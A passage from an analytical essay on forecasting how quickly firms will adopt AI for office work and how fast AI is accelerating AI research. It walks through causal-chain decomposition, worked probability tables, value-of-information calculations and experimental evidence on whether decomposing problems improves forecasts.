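Computing needs could change as well. Whitfill and Wu allow for researchers who learn about large models from small experiments, but assume that AI is no better at this than people. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) provide some evidence on a related skill in *TasteVal*. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and draw the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about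 every three months since December 2025. If the result holds for experiments on the largest models, better choices of experiments could partly make up for a shortage of chips. It is much less clear how long such gains can continue, since even a perfectly chosen experiment needs some computing power.

### AI at work on AI research

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research. AI companies are in the best position to measure this speedup.

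METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) gives some of the best outside evidence. It reports that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

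This is faster than the doubling time of about 4.3 months that Tadepalli used. If nothing else changes, the new figure raises the return to capability from 3.45 to about 4.1. But efficiency is the tighter limit in Tadepalli's model, and its return stays at 1.07. The growth of time horizons, the most striking trend in AI progress, is therefore weak evidence about efficiency, the condition most likely to fail. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about an explosion, compared with almost none for the growth rate of time horizons.

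Reports from inside Google DeepMind seem to conflict on how much AI is speeding up its own development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. A month later, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

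Both statements could be true. Suppose that over a year ideas became harder to find, which alone would have slowed progress by 20%, while AI made research 25% more productive. The index would rise at its usual rate, since 0.8 × 1.25 is 1, even though AI had made a large difference. A steady index is therefore good evidence against an explosion already under way, but only weak evidence against a feedback loop that is getting stronger. Kavukcuoglu has a commercial reason to praise the company's AI, and neither statement shows how fast progress would have been without it.

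Faster AI research would most directly affect the office question by bringing forward the date when AI can do most office tasks. If the gains are narrow, it might not do even that. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become much better at improving algorithms without improving equally at other valuable work, such as handling an insurance claim that doesn't fit the rules. If the gains are broad, AI systems would keep improving while firms were still reorganising around earlier ones.

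## Turning judgements about mechanisms into a forecast

Some of the links behind past technology outcomes probably still hold for AI, and others don't. A forecaster can turn such judgements into a probability in six steps:

1. Write a question that someone will be able to settle.
2. Draw the causal chain behind the historical outcome.
3. Mark each link as shared with the new case, altered or unknown, and note the evidence.
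4. Use past cases only for what the shared links determine.
5. Give a range for the rest.
6. Name observations that would move a link from one class to another.

Reiss (2018) argues in *Against external validity* that treating extrapolation as a problem of external validity encourages poor reasoning about evidence. These steps partly avoid that problem because they start with a question about the target, and past cases are only one kind of evidence about each link.

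### A question that someone can settle

To give a probability, the forecaster needs a question with a deadline, such as whether most firms will use AI for most of their office work within five years of AI becoming able to do it. The forecaster also needs to define each "most" and the date when the five years begin.

One possible version covers American firms with at least ten employees. The five years start when an independent test first shows AI completing 80% of a fixed sample of office tasks as well as a competent employee, and more cheaply. A firm counts if AI now does the tasks that took up more than half of its office staff's hours in the year before that date. The measure uses hours from before that date because a task that AI finishes in seconds would add almost nothing to current hours.

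Small differences in wording can change a forecast considerably. Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The question also needs a data source that will still exist at its deadline. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write and resolve 1,499 forecasting questions. An expert checked 100 of them and found three that nobody could resolve because the data were unavailable. In one case, a government shutdown had stopped data collection. A question with a deadline many years away should therefore name a second source.

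### Sorting the links

A simple chain for the office question is

capable AI → cheap access → connection to the firm's systems → reorganised work → copying by other firms → wide use

The classes below are provisional.

| Link | Class | Main reason | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap access | Altered | Firms need no new network or machinery | A lasting shortage of computing power that raises prices |
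| Connection to systems | Unknown | People still did much of this work in 2025 | Firms connecting AI without outside engineers |
| Reorganised work | Shared | Most users seem to fit AI into old routines | Firms handing over whole departments without redesigning them |
| Copying by other firms | Shared | A way of working is hard to copy | New firms quickly displacing old ones |

A shared link supports only a narrow conclusion. Suppose past technologies show that firms learn from one another at a rate of b = 0.5 a year in the diffusion equation given earlier. If that rate carries over to AI, half of all firms will use AI for most of their office work within five years only if at least about 7.6% already do at the start. Starting from 2%, reaching half would take 7.8 years. The forecaster can use this result without accepting the 41-year mean lag.

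### The worked forecast

The unknown link and the doubts about the others suggest three cases. In the first, access is cheap but the other old links hold. In the second, AI also connects itself to firms' systems. In the third, several links change, for instance because new firms built around AI replace older ones. The weights and probabilities are invented.

| Case | Weight | Probability of "yes" | Contribution |
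|---|---|---|---|
| Old links hold | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Integration is automated | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Several links change | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.36 |

Two people can accept every probability in the third column and still disagree about the forecast. Someone more impressed by the history of electricity might use weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which give 0.255. Someone who expects AI to change how firms work might use 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which give 0.45.

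The cases must not overlap and must cover everything that could happen. These three leave out changes that slow adoption, such as a law requiring a person to check everything an AI system produces. If such a law has a 10% chance and makes "yes" almost impossible, the forecast falls from 0.36 to about 0.32.

To find out which judgement matters most, the forecaster can vary each one over a range that seems plausible and leave the others alone.

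| Judgement | Range tried | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the old links (the other two weights stay in proportion) | 0.7 to 0.2 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| Probability if integration is automated | 0.25 to 0.65 | 0.28 to 0.44 |
| Division of the remaining 0.6 between the other two cases | All to the second, or all to the third | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| Probability if the old links hold | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.32 to 0.40 |
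| Probability if several links change | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.32 to 0.40 |

The forecast depends most on the weight given to the old links, and almost as much on the probability of "yes" if integration is automated. The second judgement is easy to overlook because people tend to argue more about whether AI will integrate itself than about how quickly managers would hand over work if it did.

The forecast is about 0.13 if the first, second, fourth and fifth judgements in the table all take their least favourable values, and 0.61 if they all take their most favourable. A forecaster should publish that range along with the 0.36. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* showed that knowing the direction of a change can narrow formal intervals, and it can narrow this kind of range too. Someone confident that altered links can only speed adoption could treat the probability under the old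 links as a minimum, but stricter liability rules would make that assumption wrong.

### Choosing what to watch

Suppose a survey one year into the five could find that at least a third of the firms adopting AI had connected it to their systems without outside engineers. The forecaster thinks this finding has a 10% chance if the old links hold and a 60% chance in each of the other cases, so its overall chance is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40. If the survey finds this, the weight on the old links holding falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the forecast rises to 0.465. If it doesn't, that weight rises to 0.6 and the forecast falls to 0.29.

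Forecasters can compare possible observations by their **value of information**, the amount by which each is expected to reduce uncertainty. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it as

VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

where p is the current forecast, q is the chance of a positive finding, and p₁ and p₀ are the forecasts after a positive and a negative one. H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures uncertainty in bits, and it is highest when x is 0.5. The survey is worth about 0.023 bits. Learning for certain whether the old links hold would be worth 0.099, and learning for certain whether several links had changed would be worth 0.043.

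Informative events are hard to pick in advance. Dai and colleagues asked eight AI models to name events that would soon shift the odds on 293 prediction-market questions. The best model's events provided 0.016 bits of information on average, compared with 0.007 for moments chosen at random and 0.129 for the best moments chosen in hindsight. Exact wording also mattered. One question was whether anyone would return jewels stolen from the Louvre. One model proposed watching for police to identify or arrest a suspect, and another proposed watching for police to arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits, while the charges, which came four days later, moved it by only 0.002. For the office question, a forecaster should similarly prefer early signs, such as the terms of new contracts, to official statistics that confirm them a year later.

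Interviews may help forecasters find informative questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (*Conditional Trees*, 2024) asked 24 experts and skilled forecasters which events would change their views on whether AI will cause human extinction. Eight forecasters then judged the resulting questions. Those due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. But informativeness here means how much the forecasters expected to change their minds, and it is too early to check whether they will.

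People may also be wrong about what their own forecasts depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to predict which factual sub-questions would divide their forecasts, then had them forecast the same events many times. A model forecasting whether an airline will go bankrupt might name the airline's cash reserves, but if all its forecasts then make the same assumption about cash, the differences between them must come from something else. The predicted sub-questions matched the real points of disagreement less often than a random shuffle would have, and a single forecast also missed many of those points.

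The forecasters in this study were language models, and it measured what their forecasts differed on, not what would decide the outcome. It still suggests a useful precaution for the office question, which is to have several people write separate forecasts and compare their reasons before choosing what to watch.

Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers for reconsidering a forecast, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. These triggers would help show when the five years might begin, but not how firms will then respond.

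### Errors in combining links

The most common way to combine links is to multiply their probabilities. Suppose wide use requires five links to hold, each with a probability of 0.7. Multiplying gives 0.17. But the five may depend on a shared cause, such as how well AI copes with unfamiliar situations. If each link has a probability of 0.9 when AI copes well and 0.5 when it doesn't, and the two are equally likely, each still has an overall probability of 0.7. The probability that all five hold is then (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵)/2, or 0.31, nearly twice the first answer. Multiplication is correct only if each probability is estimated assuming that the earlier links hold. The three cases in the worked forecast deal with this by grouping links that are likely to change together.

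A product of probabilities also covers only one route to the outcome. If existing firms have a 0.20 chance of changing enough to produce a "yes", and new firms have an independent 0.10 chance of producing one by replacing them, the total probability is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Firms might also pay contractors whose AI does the work. Whether this third route counts depends on the question's wording, so the forecaster has to settle that before estimating anything.

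Forecasters can also easily choose mechanisms that fit a conclusion they already hold. Someone who expects slow adoption can list liability, unwritten knowledge and cautious managers, while someone who expects fast adoption can list cheap access, plain-language instructions and competition. Both lists are accurate but incomplete. A forecaster can guard against this by drawing the causal chain before calculating anything, asking someone who disagrees to add missing links, and then testing the chain on a technology that wasn't used to design it. If a chain based on electricity also predicts decades of delay for the internet, it probably leaves out something important.

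The last error is to count one historical case several times. The adoption of electric motors involved reorganisation, learning and training, but it was one episode with one total delay, so it isn't separate evidence that each of them is slow. Suppose this history is three times as likely if organisations generally change slowly as it is if they don't. A forecaster who starts out 50% confident that they change slowly should move to 75%. Counting the history as three independent cases would give odds of 27 to 1, or 96%.

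### How confident to be in a similarity

Confidence that several assumptions all hold can't be higher than confidence in the least certain one. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that firms will copy one another at the old rate and 50% sure that they will still have to reorganise. If the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 45%. More research on copying could raise that figure only to 50%, even if it made the forecaster certain that firms will copy at the old rate.

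But assumptions about one mechanism often support each other. If a firm must redesign whole departments to benefit from AI, its competitors will probably also find the new arrangement hard to copy. Evidence for the first assumption is then indirect evidence for the second, so the chance that both hold is higher than 45%.

A doubtful assumption matters only if its failure would change the forecast. Ten causal links that might each hold or fail produce 1,024 combinations, far too many to estimate one by one. A forecaster could assume that any link with more than 90% support holds, unless its failure would be very important, and build separate cases only for the doubtful links that make a large difference to the forecast.

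The strength of the evidence matters as well as the probability. Two forecasters may both give the old links a weight of 0.4, one after studying hundreds of firms and the other on a hunch. They have the same forecast today, but the one relying on a hunch should give a wider range and expect to revise it more.

Judging a mechanism "shared" generally requires more support than judging it "altered", because, as Pérez-González and Iranzo argued, evidence about mechanisms is more trustworthy for blocking an extrapolation than for justifying one. It is especially hard to justify high confidence that managers will respond to capable AI as they responded to earlier machines, because this is what Khosrowi calls predictive extrapolation.

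### Adding a plain base rate

Suppose, again with invented figures, that in 4 of 40 past cases most firms were using a technology intensively within five years of it becoming good enough. The base rate is then 0.10. Averaging it with the causal forecast of 0.36 gives 0.23. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives more weight to probabilities near 0 or 1, results in 0.20.

Either average may count the same history twice. The forecaster has probably already used the base rate to choose 0.15 for the case in which the old links hold, raising it a little because access to AI is cheap. The causal model would give a forecast of 0.23 if the weight on the old links were 0.77 and the other two weights stayed in the same ratio to each other. Someone who believes the weight on the old links is 0.4 should notice this difference before accepting the average.

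There is still a good argument for some averaging, because the whole causal model could be wrong. All the AI forecasters that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average probabilities between 0.37 and 0.42, although only 29% of the events happened. They also found that large institutions almost never carried out an announced plan within three months. A forecaster who has a detailed explanation of how an event will happen may need to be reminded how often similar events happen.

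It therefore seems best to use the base rate within the old-links case first, and to average it in again only to allow for errors in the model as a whole. The forecaster should choose the size of that second adjustment before seeing its effect, and report the forecast with and without it.

### Whether decomposition improves forecasts

Early experiments on breaking problems into parts were encouraging. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly gave 151 people either whole problems or the same problems in parts. People did better with the parts, especially on problems they knew little about.

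MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that breaking an estimate into parts improved accuracy for some quantities and reduced it for others. They had 280 people estimate ten quantities, either directly or by multiplying estimates of the parts. Decomposition helped with five of the six very large numbers. People who directly guessed the annual number of American car accidents were typically wrong by a factor of 93, compared with 1.9 for those who used parts. With smaller numbers, decomposition made three of four estimates worse. For annual immigration from Argentina, the typical error rose from a factor of 5 to 47.

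MacGregor and Armstrong explain that decomposition works when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and the errors don't all point the same way. Multiplying two estimates that are each 20% too high gives an answer 44% too high. The office forecast may not meet the first condition, because the chance that old links still hold for AI is hardly easier to judge than the final answer. The forecast also concerns a probability, while these experiments tested estimates of quantities.

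Causal knowledge can help choose the parts. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum split annual series, such as car accidents, into components with different causes. A forecaster might, for example, predict the distance people drive separately from accidents per mile. Splitting the series more than halved the error for the nine that fully or partly met their conditions for using the method, and made little difference for the three that didn't.

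The closest test for the probabilities of events is by Bosse and colleagues. They had an AI agent write three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions. They then researched and forecast the sub-questions and gave the results to the model making the main forecast. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The version with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of random resamples of the data. The gain came from better calibration, meaning that events given, say, a 30% chance happened closer to 30% of the time. The model became slightly worse at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

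This modestly supports decomposition. The sub-questions came with extra research, some of it two days more recent, which may explain the improvement. The model also used the sub-forecasts only as background, whereas the worked forecast combines its sub-forecasts with a formula.

None of these studies compared a weighted set of causal cases with a direct guess about the same event, or measured what stating causal reasons adds by itself. Forecasters could make that comparison on questions that resolve within a year, such as what share of firms in an industry will let AI send invoices without a person checking them. They would need to write down a direct estimate before drawing the causal chain, then score both.
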